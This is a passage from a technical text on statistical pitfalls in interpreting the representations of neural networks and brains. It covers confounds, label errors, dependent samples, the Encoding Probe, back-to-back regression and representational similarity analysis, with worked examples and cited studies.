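These procedures assume that each test is valid for the null hypothesis the researcher cares about. They don't prevent false positives that arise because the model leaves out a confound or the standard errors are too small.

### Leaving out a feature

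In the running example, only tense (A) affects the units, but an encoding model that contains B alone has a coefficient of 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 for B. Adding A to the model reduces B's expected coefficient to zero.

The unit's average activation really does differ by 0.04 between sentences with and without B, so neither more data nor a stricter threshold removes the effect. With 400 sentences, the standard error is 0.05, and B would rarely pass a corrected test. With 10,000 sentences, the standard error is 0.01 and the expected t is 4, so about half of the 768 units in a layer would pass the layer's Bonferroni threshold of 3.99.

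In research on language models and the brain, the encoding model's features are a network's activations, which it uses to predict each voxel's response. Several studies found that even networks with random weights predict brain responses better than chance, and some researchers took this as a sign that the transformer architecture is itself brain-like. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) looked for a simpler explanation in fMRI recordings of people reading short passages. A sentence's length and its position in the passage predicted the responses better on their own than in combination with the untrained network's activations.

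A non-linear step in the random network's first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. The analysis summed these outputs over the words of a sentence, so longer sentences had larger totals. The network also carried information about each word's position, because the vectors that mark position in the text differ from one another even before training.

Feghhi and colleagues then tested whether the untrained network explained anything in each voxel beyond what length and position explained. At the uncorrected 5% level, 1.83% of voxels were significant in one experiment and 1.33% in the other, and none survived false-discovery-rate control. A valid test would produce about 5% by chance, so even the uncorrected counts are no evidence that the untrained network contributed anything. For the trained network, length, position and context-independent word vectors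 accounted for most of the score, and the small remainder was related to word sense and sentence structure.

### Controls with errors in them

Errors in the tense labels mislead an encoding model just as they mislead conditional probing, and for least squares there is a formula for the size of the effect. Suppose an automatic tagger supplied the labels. Call the tagger's version A′, scaled to have variance 1, and let r be the squared correlation between A and A′. Let β be A's true coefficient in a unit and ρ the correlation between A and B. If the tagger's errors are unrelated to B and to the unit's noise, then:

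- cov(x, A′) = β√r
- cov(x, B) = βρ
- corr(A′, B) = ρ√r

For two predictors with variance 1, least squares gives B the coefficient

b_B = [cov(x, B) − cov(x, A′) · corr(A′, B)] / [1 − corr(A′, B)²]

Substituting the three quantities gives

b_B = (βρ − βρr) / (1 − rρ²) = βρ(1 − r) / (1 − rρ²)

The coefficient on B is zero when the labels are perfect (r = 1) and βρ when they are useless (r = 0), the same as when the model omits tense. For values of r in between, the coefficient on B includes part of the effect.

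Even a small rate of labelling errors can matter. If the tagger flips 5.3% of the labels at random, the correlation between A and A′ is 1 − 2 × 0.053 = 0.894, so r is about 0.8. With ρ = 0.8, B's estimated coefficient is 0.8 × 0.2/(1 − 0.8 × 0.64) = 0.328 times A's true coefficient, or 0.0164. The estimated coefficient for A′, the mislabelled tense feature, is 0.033, so B appears to be half as important as tense even though it affects no unit.

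A larger sample makes this false result more certain, because the standard error shrinks and the 0.0164 does not:

| Sentences | Expected t for B | Chance of significance at 5%, per unit | Units passing Bonferroni, of 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.23 | 5.6% | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.15 | 21% | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 3.62 | 95% | about 270 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.5 | almost 100% | 768 |

Pooling the units produces the error with far fewer sentences. In about 27% of samples of 400 sentences and nearly all samples of 2,000, a test based on the sum of squared t values, which detects distributed features that single-unit tests miss, would wrongly indicate that B contributes.

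Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) examined the general problem in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. In their example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the association. If the researcher instead controls for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a *reliability* (the r of the formula) of 0.4, the association remains significant in 92% of simulated data sets of 120 days.

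They also calculated how often this would happen in typical research settings, with the predictor and the control measured equally reliably. For a study of 30,000 people with correlations of 0.2, the false-positive rate was 76% at a reliability of 0.4 and still 25% at 0.8. The error is usually worst at moderate reliabilities, between about 0.3 and 0.7, because very poor measurements make any effect hard to detect, including the spurious one.

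Westfall and Yarkoni recommend *structural equation models*, which treat the true feature as an unobserved variable and include the measurement error explicitly. These models require either several measurements of the same feature or an assumption about how reliable the measurement is. If the reliability has to be assumed, Westfall and Yarkoni advise repeating the analysis over a range of plausible values to see whether the conclusion changes.

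With text, a researcher can often estimate the reliability by checking a sample of the labels by hand. In the example, dividing both cov(x, A′) and corr(A′, B) by 0.894 recovers the true values of 0.05 and 0.8, so the numerator of B's coefficient becomes 0.04 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0. This correction assumes random errors, so it doesn't apply to a tagger that uses "yesterday" as a clue to tense, because that tagger's errors depend on B. Reliability is even harder to estimate for a broad control, such as word vectors that stand in for everything about a word's identity.

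A ridge penalty has a similar effect on the weights even when the labels are perfect. In the two-feature model, B's expected coefficient is βρk/((1 + k)² − ρ²), where k = λ/n. With 400 sentences and λ = 40, the expected coefficients are 0.007 for B and 0.040 for A. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against interpreting fitted weights when the predictors are correlated or the fit includes a penalty, both of which apply here. A non-zero ridge weight therefore isn't evidence that a feature contributes. Shuffling B within each tense gives a fair comparison if the tense labels are right, because the shuffled copies of B receive the same spurious weight.

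### Misreading a pair of tests

Some false positives come from comparing a significant result with a non-significant one. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, found this in research on the striatum, a deep brain region that helps to select actions. Many neuroscientists believe that its neurons represent *action values*, the rewards an animal expects from each action. Researchers commonly regress a neuron's firing on the values of two actions and classify the neuron as an action-value neuron if exactly one coefficient is significant.

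In one simulation, neurons encoded only the probability of choosing one of the actions, and the learner never computed action values. A test for action-value neurons classified 38% of them as action-value neurons, compared with 9.5% expected by chance. The probability of choosing an action is correlated positively with that action's value and negatively with the other action's value. Because the firing is noisy, often only one of these correlations reaches significance, and the test then classifies the neuron as encoding a single action value.

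Westfall and Yarkoni describe the same mistake in claims that a new psychological measure is better than an old one because only the new one is a significant predictor. If the two measures are equally good, the false-positive rate first rises with sample size, typically to between 50% and 65%, then falls once the sample is large enough for both to be significant. Testing the difference between the two coefficients avoids this mistake. Someone claiming that a unit in a network is selective for tense but not for some related feature should likewise test whether the two weights differ in magnitude.

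### Observations that are not independent

In the running example, the standard error of a coefficient is 1/√n, which assumes n independent observations. Suppose the observations are words from the 40 documents in the earlier decoding example, where a coin toss decides each document's label. In many networks, two words from the same document will have similar activations because they share a context and a topic. If their activations in some unit have a correlation of 0.3 and each document has m observations, the true variance of the coefficient is 1 + (m − 1) × 0.3 times the 1/n that the formula implies.

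Treating ten sentences from each of 40 documents as separate observations inflates the variance of the t values by a factor of 3.7, and a test at the 5% level then rejects a true null hypothesis of no information 31% of the time. With 100 words from each document, the factor is 30.7 and the false-positive rate is 72%. The t values then have a standard deviation of 5.5 instead of 1, so about 47% of the 768 units would pass even a Bonferroni-corrected threshold. Averaging the activations within each document and testing the 40 averages avoids the problem, because the documents are the independent observations.

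Signals that drift slowly over time have the same problem. In *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, Meijer (2021) correlated the firing of 40,010 neurons in 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin at the time of the recording. The correlation was significant for 70.5% of the neurons, and for 34.7% after Bonferroni correction. When he replaced the price with random numbers, only 4.9% were significant. When he shuffled the individual price points to obtain a null distribution, 41.5% were still significant, because a shuffled price no longer drifts.

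Statisticians have called these *nonsense correlations* since the 1920s. Two unrelated signals will often rise and fall together by chance if each changes direction only a few times during a recording. In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them to predict a separately generated behavioural variable. The standard regression test was significant in all 1,000 simulations. Harris used decoding regressions and Meijer tested single neurons, so the error doesn't depend on which variable the researcher tries to predict.

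Harris also found that several popular remedies, including cross-validation and removing trends, could give false-positive rates of up to 100%. The methods that worked compare the real pairing of signals with other pairings that preserve the drift:

- In the *pseudosession* method, the experimenter has generated the behavioural variable at random, and generates many more versions in the same way for comparison.
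- *Session permutation* pairs the neural activity of one session with the behaviour from another. It needs at least five sessions, which can be paired in 120 ways.
- The *linear shift* method moves one signal in time relative to the other. It requires one of them to be *stationary*, meaning that its statistical properties don't depend on the time since the start of the recording.

With price series from other dates, Meijer's rate of significant neurons fell to 5.6%, and with the linear shift method to 4.2%.

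The same weakness affected the evidence for action values, since an animal's estimate of a reward changes slowly as it learns. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rate followed a random walk, unrelated to any task, and the standard regression test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons. Doubling the length of the experiment didn't reduce this proportion. They then reanalysed real recordings from the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. The standard test found action values in 32% of the neurons, and a test that compared each neuron's own session with other sessions found them in 3.6%. The stricter test has less power, however. In simulations it identified 29% of true action-value neurons, compared with 42% for the standard test.

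Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with recordings from several brain areas in rats. They pointed out that rewards in such experiments tend to follow similar schedules, so action values are correlated across sessions and session permutation may reject real effects. Even so, the proportion of action-value neurons remained above chance under session permutation in several areas, including parts of the striatum. In simulated neurons that drifted about as much as the recorded ones, the ordinary regression produced a little over 10% false positives where 5% was expected, far fewer than in the random-walk simulation. The size of the error appears to depend on how strongly the recorded signals drift, and earlier findings that relied on this regression are unreliable but may still be correct.

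A network with fixed weights doesn't drift, so dependence between samples can come only from the inputs. A researcher can therefore remove much of it by taking one sentence from each document and presenting it without its context. If the question requires continuous text, the researcher can pair the activations for one text with the labels of another, which is the counterpart of session permutation.

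Random splits of dependent data inflate encoding scores as they do decoding scores. When Feghhi and colleagues divided brain scans at random, as earlier studies had done, features containing no language predicted the scans better than the language model GPT2-XL did. These features indicated only which passage a scan came from and which scans were close together in time. They accounted for 81.5% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 62.7% in the other. Holding out whole passages changed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers almost completely, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between layer scores under the two kinds of split. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for encoding models, also reports inflated scores for random splits. Keeping the test data in continuous blocks reduced the inflation, and trimming the boundaries between blocks reduced it further.

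In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) applied a stricter standard to predictions of brain responses from language models. In 196 of 414 comparisons, the model's features predicted responses better than a baseline of simple nuisance features, but in none did they also beat the best of several controls. The most successful controls included the model's own features shifted in time and random features with the same autocorrelation. These results are good evidence that the uncorrected scores overstated the match, but weaker evidence that there was no match. A small real advantage can easily fall short of the best of many noisy controls, and some controls, such as shuffling word order, keep part of the linguistic information.

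### Predicting a code from the wrong features

Even a valid test on independent data can mislead a researcher about *how* a system represents something. Suppose a system represents the whole numbers from 0 to 99,999 with 17 units, one for each binary digit. A researcher who doesn't know this fits an encoding model with the five decimal digits as features.

The model will predict some units fairly well. The unit for the largest binary digit is on for every number from 65,536 up, and a linear function of the decimal digits explains about 68% of its variance. The last decimal digit even explains 3% of the variance of the unit that distinguishes odd from even numbers, because the odd digits average 5 and the even ones 4. The model will also predict the patterns of new numbers better than chance. Yet no unit represents a decimal digit, so it would be wrong to conclude that the system works in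 decimal.

The prediction succeeds because the two notations are systematically related. This can easily happen with language. Ratings of how strongly words evoke colours, sounds or movements might predict activity in a brain area whose code is actually based on which words tend to occur together, because words with similar ratings also tend to occur in similar contexts. Successful prediction does rule out an arbitrary relationship. If the system had assigned a random pattern to each number, no set of digits would predict the patterns of numbers absent from the training data.

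Adding more features to the model does not solve this problem in general. A number's binary digits determine its decimal digits and vice versa, so each set contributes nothing once the other is known, and the no-contribution null hypothesis is true for both. The two sets differ in how simply they map to the units. A linear model predicts every unit perfectly from the binary digits but only partly from the decimal digits.

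The researcher therefore has to compare several plausible feature sets under the same restrictions and see how much each leaves unexplained. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend the same for brain research, because a single significant encoding model rules out few theories. The comparison is easier in an artificial network, where none of the unexplained part can be due to measurement noise. But the best feature set tested may still be a translation of a better one that nobody has tried.

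### Significance when inputs are unlimited

A researcher can run millions of inputs through a language model, and with that many, almost any effect becomes significant. Suppose a feature shifts a unit by 0.001 standard deviations of the noise in each direction, which explains one millionth of the unit's variance. With 25 million independent inputs, the expected t is 5, enough to pass even the Bonferroni threshold for all 82,944 tests. Few properties of text are completely unrelated to one another, so hardly any coefficient in a real network will be exactly zero, and a significant result mostly shows that the sample was large.

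The size of the coefficient and its confidence interval are more informative than the p-value. Here the 95% interval would run from about 0.0006 to 0.0014, which rules out anything but a tiny effect. However, an effect that is small in each unit can still be large across the layer. In the running example, an effect of 0.05 in each of the 768 units gives the ideal decoder for tense an accuracy of 91.7%, while an effect of 0.001 in each would give it only 51.1%. The size of the effect across the whole layer therefore separates these two cases much better than a p-value does.

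A large effect can still come from confounding. The mislabelled tense feature gave B a spurious effect of 0.0164, and a real effect of that size would be enough on its own for a decoder to reach 67.5% accuracy. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for label errors or missing features, so with a million sentences it would be narrow but centred on the wrong value.

Extra test data can also make a researcher too confident when comparing two fitted models. *Testing for context-dependent changes in neural encoding in naturalistic experiments* describes this problem for decoders trained in two contexts and tested on the same data. The two training samples differ by chance, so the decoders will have slightly different accuracies even if the neural code is identical in both contexts. With a large enough test set, that difference becomes statistically significant. Encoding models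 are open to the same error. To check for it, the researcher has to refit both models on several new training samples and see whether the difference keeps the same direction.

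## Regression with all features and all units

An ordinary decoding probe omits the features correlated with the one under test, and a univariate encoding analysis tends to miss features that many units encode weakly. Two regression methods address both problems by analyzing several features and a whole layer together. The Encoding Probe predicts the layer from the features and measures how much worse the prediction gets without each set of features. Back-to-back regression decodes every feature, then tests which true features explain the decoded values. Both methods can distinguish feature A from feature B in the running example, but a feature can score high on one method and close to zero on the other.

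### How the Encoding Probe measures a contribution

Shen and colleagues fit a ridge regression from all their features to the activation vector. They score it on held-out data by its *unexplained variance* (UV), which is 1 − R².

They then remove one set of features, refit the regression with a new search for the best penalty, and compute UV again. The increase in UV is that set's contribution.

With plenty of data, the running example would give these values:

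| Features in the model | UV |
|---|---|
| Tense (A) and "yesterday" (B) | 0.9975 |
| A only | 0.9975 |
| B only | 0.9984 |
| Neither | 1.0000 |

Removing B changes nothing, so B correctly gets a contribution of zero. A explains 0.0025 of the variance on its own, but removing it raises UV by only 0.0009 because B still explains the other 0.0016. That 0.0016 is not counted in either feature's contribution. If the model contained two identical copies of A, both would have a contribution of zero. A small contribution may therefore mean only that another set contains the same information. Shen and colleagues also remove two sets together, which reveals the variance that both sets can explain.

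Ridge regression fits each unit separately, so the Encoding Probe combines the units only in its score, which sums their squared errors. This sum is enough to detect a distributed feature.

The score can be hard to interpret in a small sample, though. Suppose a researcher fits tense alone by least squares on 320 sentences and tests on the other 80. Sampling error in the weights lowers the expected R² by 1/320, or 0.0031. Tense explains only 0.0025 of the variance, so the expected R² is slightly negative (−0.0006). With shuffled tense labels it would be −0.0031. The real score is about five standard deviations above the shuffled ones, so the effect is easy to detect if the researcher compares the real score with the shuffled scores instead of with zero.

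Summing squared errors also gives more influence to units with a large variance. If one of the 768 units had a standard deviation of 10 and the rest had 1, that unit would account for 100/867, or 12%, of the total variance. A feature that affected only this unit could then appear to matter more than one that affected hundreds of others.

### Models, features and controls

Shen and colleagues mainly studied BERT and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers of 768 units that learned from 960 hours of audiobook recordings. The base version had no further training. The second was fine-tuned to transcribe speech, and Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the third themselves to identify speakers. They used five sets of features:

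- *Acoustics*: 25 measurements of a 20-millisecond stretch of sound, such as loudness and pitch.
- *Phonetics*: the probability of each phone at that moment, estimated by separate software.
- *Speaker*: one column per speaker, equal to 1 for that speaker's recordings and 0 otherwise.
- *Syntax*: part of speech, grammatical relation, the word's position in the sentence and in the syntax tree, the depth of the tree, and the number of words.
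- *Lexicon*: the word's fastText vector, a list of 100 numbers that is the same wherever the word occurs.

For the speech models, each observation was a *frame*, the short slice of audio that the model processes as one item. Up to 15 frames from each recording gave about 230,000 observations. BERT divides text into subword tokens, and up to ten tokens from each sentence gave about 180,000 observations. In both cases, 80% of the data was used for training.

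Repeating the sampling with ten other random seeds gave 95% confidence intervals less than 0.002 wide for the mean differences in UV. Sampling is therefore unlikely to explain large gaps between feature sets, but a contribution as small as A's 0.0009 might not be distinguishable from sampling variation.

Removing a set also leaves the regression with fewer columns, which might affect its score. Shen and colleagues checked this in the speaker experiment by shuffling a set across observations instead of removing it, which kept the number of columns the same. The results were nearly identical.

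A set with more columns can still explain more variance simply because it describes the input in more detail. When Shen and colleagues compressed the fastText vectors to 25 dimensions, the size of the acoustic set, the vectors kept on average about 57% of their contribution to wav2vec2-base. With ten dimensions, the vectors kept about 29%. Rankings of different feature sets within one model therefore depend partly on how finely the researcher describes each property. Shen and colleagues put more trust in comparisons of the same set across models.

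### Speaker identity in speech models

Before using the Encoding Probe, Shen and colleagues decoded speaker identity and phones from every layer of wav2vec2-base. These are some of the balanced accuracies, where layer 0 is the input to the first transformer layer:

| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.7% | 39.9% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| 6 | 45.7% | 69.8% |
| 9 | 63.6% | 70.3% |
| 12 | 94.5% | 46.3% |

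In the base and transcription models, removing the acoustic features raised UV more than removing speaker identity did at every layer, including the last. The number of columns can't explain this, because the acoustic set has 25 columns and the speaker set has more than 200. Phonetic features also contributed more than speaker identity. The last row therefore does not show that the final layer is mostly about the speaker.

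Fine-tuning for transcription reduced the contribution of speaker identity. It also made phonetics more important in the upper layers and acoustics less so. This makes sense for a model that has to produce the same words whoever is speaking.

The model fine-tuned to identify speakers changed far more. From about layer 7 upwards, removing acoustics or phonetics barely raised UV, while removing speaker identity raised it almost to 1. In layers 9 to 12, the full set of features explained most of the variance. Because the speaker columns are only zeros and ones, a regression on them alone predicts little more than each speaker's average activation. A UV near zero therefore means the model produced almost the same activations for every frame from a given speaker, whatever the person was saying.

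That result probably depends on the choice of recordings. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same 100-hour collection they used for probing, so it had already learned to recognise these speakers. Another wav2vec2 model, fine-tuned to identify speakers from a different collection, gave results much like the base model's on the same recordings. They suggest that the unfamiliar data or differences in fine-tuning could be responsible. Testing their own model on new speakers would show whether its upper layers still discard everything but the voice.

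Phones remained decodable from the top layers of the speaker model well above baseline, even though phonetics contributed almost nothing there. Similarly, speakers were decodable from the transcription model, even though the speaker contribution was very small.

### Decodability and share of variance

In the running example, tense explains only 0.25% of the variance in the layer, but an ideal decoder reads it with 91.7% accuracy. There is a simple relationship between the two numbers when all d units have the same amount of independent noise and carry the feature equally strongly:

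accuracy = Φ(√(d · R² / (1 − R²)))

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. With d = 768, accuracy is Φ(√(768 × 0.0025)) = Φ(1.386) = 91.7%. If the layer had 100 units of the same kind, accuracy would be 69.1%, and with 7,680 units it would be above 99.99%. The share of variance would be 0.25% in all three layers. Decoding accuracy rises with every additional unit that carries the feature, but the share of variance does not grow because it is an average over the units.

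The relationship does not hold when the units' noise is correlated. In the earlier two-unit example, x₁ = 0.05 · A + e and x₂ = e, so subtracting x₂ from x₁ leaves 0.05 · A, which determines tense exactly. Yet tense accounts for only 0.0025/2.0025, or 0.12%, of the pair's variance. The Encoding Probe can't detect that the two units together determine tense, because it never uses one unit to cancel the noise in another.

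The small score for tense is correct as a measure of variance, since nearly all the variation in the layer comes from other properties of the sentences. The researcher makes a type-II error only if they conclude from the score that the layer contains little information about tense.

It is less clear whether share of variance measures how much a feature *matters* to the network. Shen and colleagues describe a contribution as reflecting how much a feature shapes the representation, which is true of the activations but may not be true of what the network does with them. Suppose the layer in the running example were stretched by a factor of 20 along the direction given by the signs sⱼ. Tense would now account for about 40% of the variance instead of 0.25%, while ideal decoding accuracy would still be 91.7%. If the next layer's weights along that direction were 20 times smaller, the two layers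 together would compute exactly what they did before. (In a transformer, the steps that normalise activations would complicate this.)

Training may favour larger signals for important features, because many training procedures penalise large weights and a network needs large weights to amplify a weak signal. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, the features explained more of the variance in the network trained with such a penalty than in the one trained without it. A large share of the variance is therefore some evidence that training favoured a feature, but a small share is poor evidence that the network does not use it.

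### Syntax and word identity

The second experiment by Shen and colleagues dealt with a possible confound in earlier work. In 2023, some of the same researchers had found that probes could decode syntactic properties from speech models, but they suspected that the probes relied on information about the words.

In BERT and in the base and transcription versions of wav2vec2, removing the lexical features raised UV more than removing the syntactic ones. Because removing the syntactic features raised UV even with the lexical features still in the regression, Shen and colleagues conclude that the models encode syntactic information beyond what the lexical features explain. The lexical and syntactic contributions were both larger in BERT than in the speech models, and fine-tuning for transcription increased both.

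This is good evidence that the syntactic features explain something the fastText vectors don't. It is weaker evidence that they explain something beyond word identity, because a linear model can't fully recover word identity from the vectors. A linear classifier predicted part of speech from them with only 62.8% accuracy and grammatical relation with 41.7%. Many words have only one part of speech, so a table listing each word's usual part of speech would do considerably better. The syntactic labels can therefore supply information about the word that the vectors leave out, just as B took over part of the effect of the mislabelled tense feature. The introduction to the Encoding Probe describes a model with word identities as features, and one column for each common word would be a stricter control than fastText.

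Word identity can't explain the whole syntactic contribution if part of it comes from features such as tree depth or position in the sentence. The fastText vectors predicted tree depth with an R² of only 0.03 and position with 0.01. But position isn't necessarily syntactic. BERT adds a vector for each token's position to its input, so some of the contribution could come from position alone. A more direct test would be to remove the part-of-speech and grammatical-relation labels while keeping position and length in the model.

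### Back-to-back regression

King, Charton and colleagues (2020), in *Back-to-back regression*, combine a decoding step with an encoding step in a method for analysing brain recordings. *Neural dynamics of phoneme sequences reveal position-invariant code for content and order*, a study of people listening to stories, applies it as follows, with X for the activations and Y for the features:

1. Divide the inputs at random into two halves.
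2. On the first half, fit a ridge decoder for every feature: G = (X₁ᵀX₁ + λI)⁻¹X₁ᵀY₁.
3. Use these decoders to predict the features in the second half: Ŷ₂ = X₂G.
4. Still on the second half, regress each decoded feature on all the true features: H = (Y₂ᵀY₂ + μI)⁻¹Y₂ᵀŶ₂, where μ is the penalty for this step.
5. Read the diagonal of H, which contains the weight of each true feature in predicting its own decoded version.
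6. Repeat with new random halves and average the results. The study used 100 splits.

In the running example, the ideal least-squares decoder for tense gives a value of 0.66 · A plus noise. The decoder for B has the same weights multiplied by 0.8, so it gives 0.53 · A plus noise. If the second regression has no penalty, the expected matrix H is:

| | Decoded A | Decoded B |
|---|---|---|
| **True A** | **0.66** | 0.53 |
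| **True B** | 0 | **0** |

The diagonal entries are 0.66 for tense and 0 for B. The decoder for B predicts B, but once the regression includes the true tense labels, B explains nothing more about the decoded values. If B were the only feature in the analysis, its entry would be 0.42.

B's entry is zero even if the decoder is a poor one. Any weights w fitted on the first half turn a new sentence's activations into

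w₁x₁ + … + w₇₆₈x₇₆₈ = 0.05 · (w₁s₁ + … + w₇₆₈s₇₆₈) · A + (w₁e₁ + … + w₇₆₈e₇₆₈)

and B appears nowhere on the right. Bad weights make the decoded value noisier, which reduces the power to detect tense but doesn't create an effect of B.

This argument holds only if the two regressions use separate halves of the sentences. With 768 units and 200 sentences, an unpenalised decoder could reproduce every B label in its own training half exactly. Regressing those decoded values on the true features of the same sentences would give B an entry of 1. A large penalty in the second regression would also give B a false nonzero entry, because ridge regression spreads weight across correlated features. With μ equal to a tenth of the number of sentences in the second half, B's entry would be 0.07 instead of 0. The second regression usually has few predictors, so a researcher can often omit the penalty.

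Back-to-back regression has far more power than separate regressions for each unit. With 400 sentences and both features in the model, the expected t for tense in a single unit is 0.6. If back-to-back regression uses 200 of those sentences to fit a decoder that weights each unit by its covariance with tense, the expected t in the other 200 is about 7. Because its first step is multivariate, the method also works on the two-unit example where the Encoding Probe fails. The decoder subtracts x₂ from x₁, which recovers tense exactly, so the entry for tense is 1.

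Back-to-back regression ends with an encoding step that predicts the decoded feature, not the activations. The entry of 0.66 for tense therefore measures how well the decoder can recover tense, not the share of the layer's variance that tense explains, which is still 0.25%. The phoneme study adds up the entries for all features, takes the highest total at any moment as a ceiling, and reports each feature's fraction of this ceiling as a proportion of variance explained. Tense would score 100% by this measure in the running example.

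### Label errors and curved relationships

Both methods rely on an accurate measurement of the confound. Suppose the tense labels come from the tagger described earlier, which gets 5.3% of them wrong at random. The decoder for B still outputs 0.53 · A plus noise, but the second regression now uses the tagger's labels in place of A. By the imperfect-control formula, B's coefficient is 0.328 times A's true coefficient of 0.53, or 0.17.

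| | True labels: A | True labels: B | Tagger's labels: A | Tagger's labels: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding Probe contribution | 0.0009 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| Back-to-back entry | 0.66 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

B appears to be almost half as important as tense in back-to-back regression and about a quarter as important in the Encoding Probe, where contributions depend on squared coefficients. The higher power of back-to-back regression makes the mistake more likely, since B's expected t is already about 2 in a single split of 400 sentences.

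*Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* discusses the same problem in research on replay, the brain's reactivation of sequences of past experience. The paper recommends adding variables that correlate with the badly measured one but have different errors, and argues that this can make the bias negligible. In the running example, a second, equally accurate tagger with independent errors would lower B's entry from 0.17 to 0.11, and five such taggers would lower it to 0.05. Real taggers tend to fail on the same difficult sentences, so the improvement would usually be smaller.

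Even with accurate labels, a regression can produce a false positive if the confound has a curved effect and the model assumes a straight line. Suppose sentences are equally likely to be short, medium or long, and a unit is 1 for long sentences and 0 for all others. Subordinate clauses occur in 90% of the long sentences and 10% of the rest, but have no effect on the unit. A regression that codes length as −1, 0 or 1 gives subordinate clauses a coefficient of 0.35, because a straight line can't describe a unit that responds only to long sentences. Giving each length category its own column reduces the coefficient to zero. In both methods, a researcher should try several ways of coding an important confound before concluding that a correlated feature contributes.

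### Simulations and brain recordings

Unfold Toolbox's *Motivation for BacktoBack* demonstrates the basic correction in simulated brain recordings. The simulated signal responds to the size of a person's eye movements and to whether the person is looking at a cat or a dog. The demonstration adds a label, "tomato" or "carrot", that has no effect on the signal but has a correlation of 0.57 with eye-movement size. The vegetable label is easy to decode when it is analysed alone. Its apparent effect vanishes when back-to-back regression also includes eye-movement size, but the animal's effect remains. The simulation measures eye movements without error, so it confirms that the method handles correlated features but doesn't test the method on features measured with error.

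King and colleagues ran a broader set of simulations to see which method best identified the features that had generated the data. Besides encoding and decoding regressions, they tried canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares. Both methods find weighted sums of the features and weighted sums of the measurements that are as strongly related as possible, the first by maximizing correlation and the second by maximizing covariance. These sums can mix several features, whereas back-to-back regression gives one number for each feature. Their preprint, *Discriminating the Influence of Correlated Factors from Multivariate Observations* (2020), reports that back-to-back regression outperformed least squares and both of these methods when the features were correlated. The published version makes the more cautious claim that back-to-back regression "can outperform" the alternatives.

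King and colleagues tested back-to-back regression on real data, using magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from 102 people doing a reading task. MEG measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Long words tend to be rare, so word length and word frequency are correlated. Earlier research had found that length affects early brain responses and frequency affects late ones, so they could check their results against this pattern. Back-to-back regression separated the two effects better than the other techniques did. The published version adds about a hundred fMRI recordings and reports that the method separated the contribution of word length in early visual responses from that of word frequency in late associative responses.

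The expected timing is a useful check, but it is less exact than the known answer in a simulation, because some late activity might depend on word length. Researchers can also measure length more accurately than frequency. They can count a word's letters, but they have to estimate its frequency from a collection of texts that may not match what a particular reader has read. By the imperfect-control formula, this would lead the regression to attribute some of frequency's effect to length. The reverse error would be much less likely, as long as the effect of length is close to linear.

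The phoneme study shows why the method appeals to researchers with noisy recordings. The researchers analysed MEG from 21 people, recorded with 208 sensors, using 31 features that included phonetic properties and nuisance variables such as stress and syllable position. Peak decoding accuracy was mostly only 1 to 2 percentage points above chance, and the effects were detectable because each person had heard thousands of speech sounds. The researchers rejected ordinary decoding because it couldn't separate the correlated features, and ordinary encoding because each sensor picks up so little of the signal. A later MEG study of speech, *Hierarchical dynamic coding coordinates speech comprehension in the human brain*, used back-to-back regression with 54 features.

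Both studies tested whether the entries differed from zero consistently across participants. With a single neural network, the researcher has to test consistency across independent inputs instead. The 100 random splits can't be used for this because they all reuse the same sentences.

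## Modelling distances between activations

*Metric-learning encoding models* (MLEMs) predict the distance between a network's activations for two inputs, whereas the Encoding Probe and back-to-back regression predict values for single inputs. If sentences that differ in tense tend to lie further apart than sentences that share a tense, tense affects how the activations are arranged, regardless of how many units encode it.

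### Representational similarity analysis

MLEMs build on *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a way to compare two systems whose units don't correspond, such as a brain and a network. Salle, Jalouzot and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, follow the standard procedure. They compute the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs in each system, then take the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. Rotating a layer's axes doesn't change these distances, so RSA, unlike single-unit tests, doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes. However, the distances don't show what any single unit does, so Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Representational models*, treat RSA and encoding analysis as complementary, the first for differences between population responses and the second for the tuning of single responses. Feature-reweighted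 RSA learns a weight for each of the model's units, instead of weighting them all equally, so that the model's distances match the target's as closely as possible. Kaniuth and Hebart (2022), in *Feature-reweighted representational similarity analysis*, found that this markedly improved the match between image networks and several fMRI and behavioural data sets, and affected which network matched best.

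That second effect is a reason for caution. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) warns that when researchers fit weights in this way, the best-fitting model may not be the right one. It describes tests by Han and colleagues in which the target activations came from a known network. CKA, a similarity measure without fitted weights, ranked the true network highest whenever it was among the candidates. Linear regression, which fits weights, identified most of the networks but not all. However, when the true network was missing, regression was somewhat less likely to pick the wrong family of networks. MLEMs also learn weights, but only one for each feature on the researcher's list, which means between 9 and 25 in the BERT experiments.

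### From pairs of sentences to feature weights

Jalouzot and colleagues fit an MLEM in four steps:

1. For every pair of inputs, compute D², the squared distance between their activation vectors.
2. For the same pair, write a vector Δ with a 1 for each feature on which the inputs differ and a 0 for each feature they share.
3. Predict the squared distance as ΔᵀWΔ, where W is a table of weights with one row and one column per feature.
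4. Choose the W that minimises the sum of (ΔᵀWΔ − D²)² over all pairs, plus a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights.

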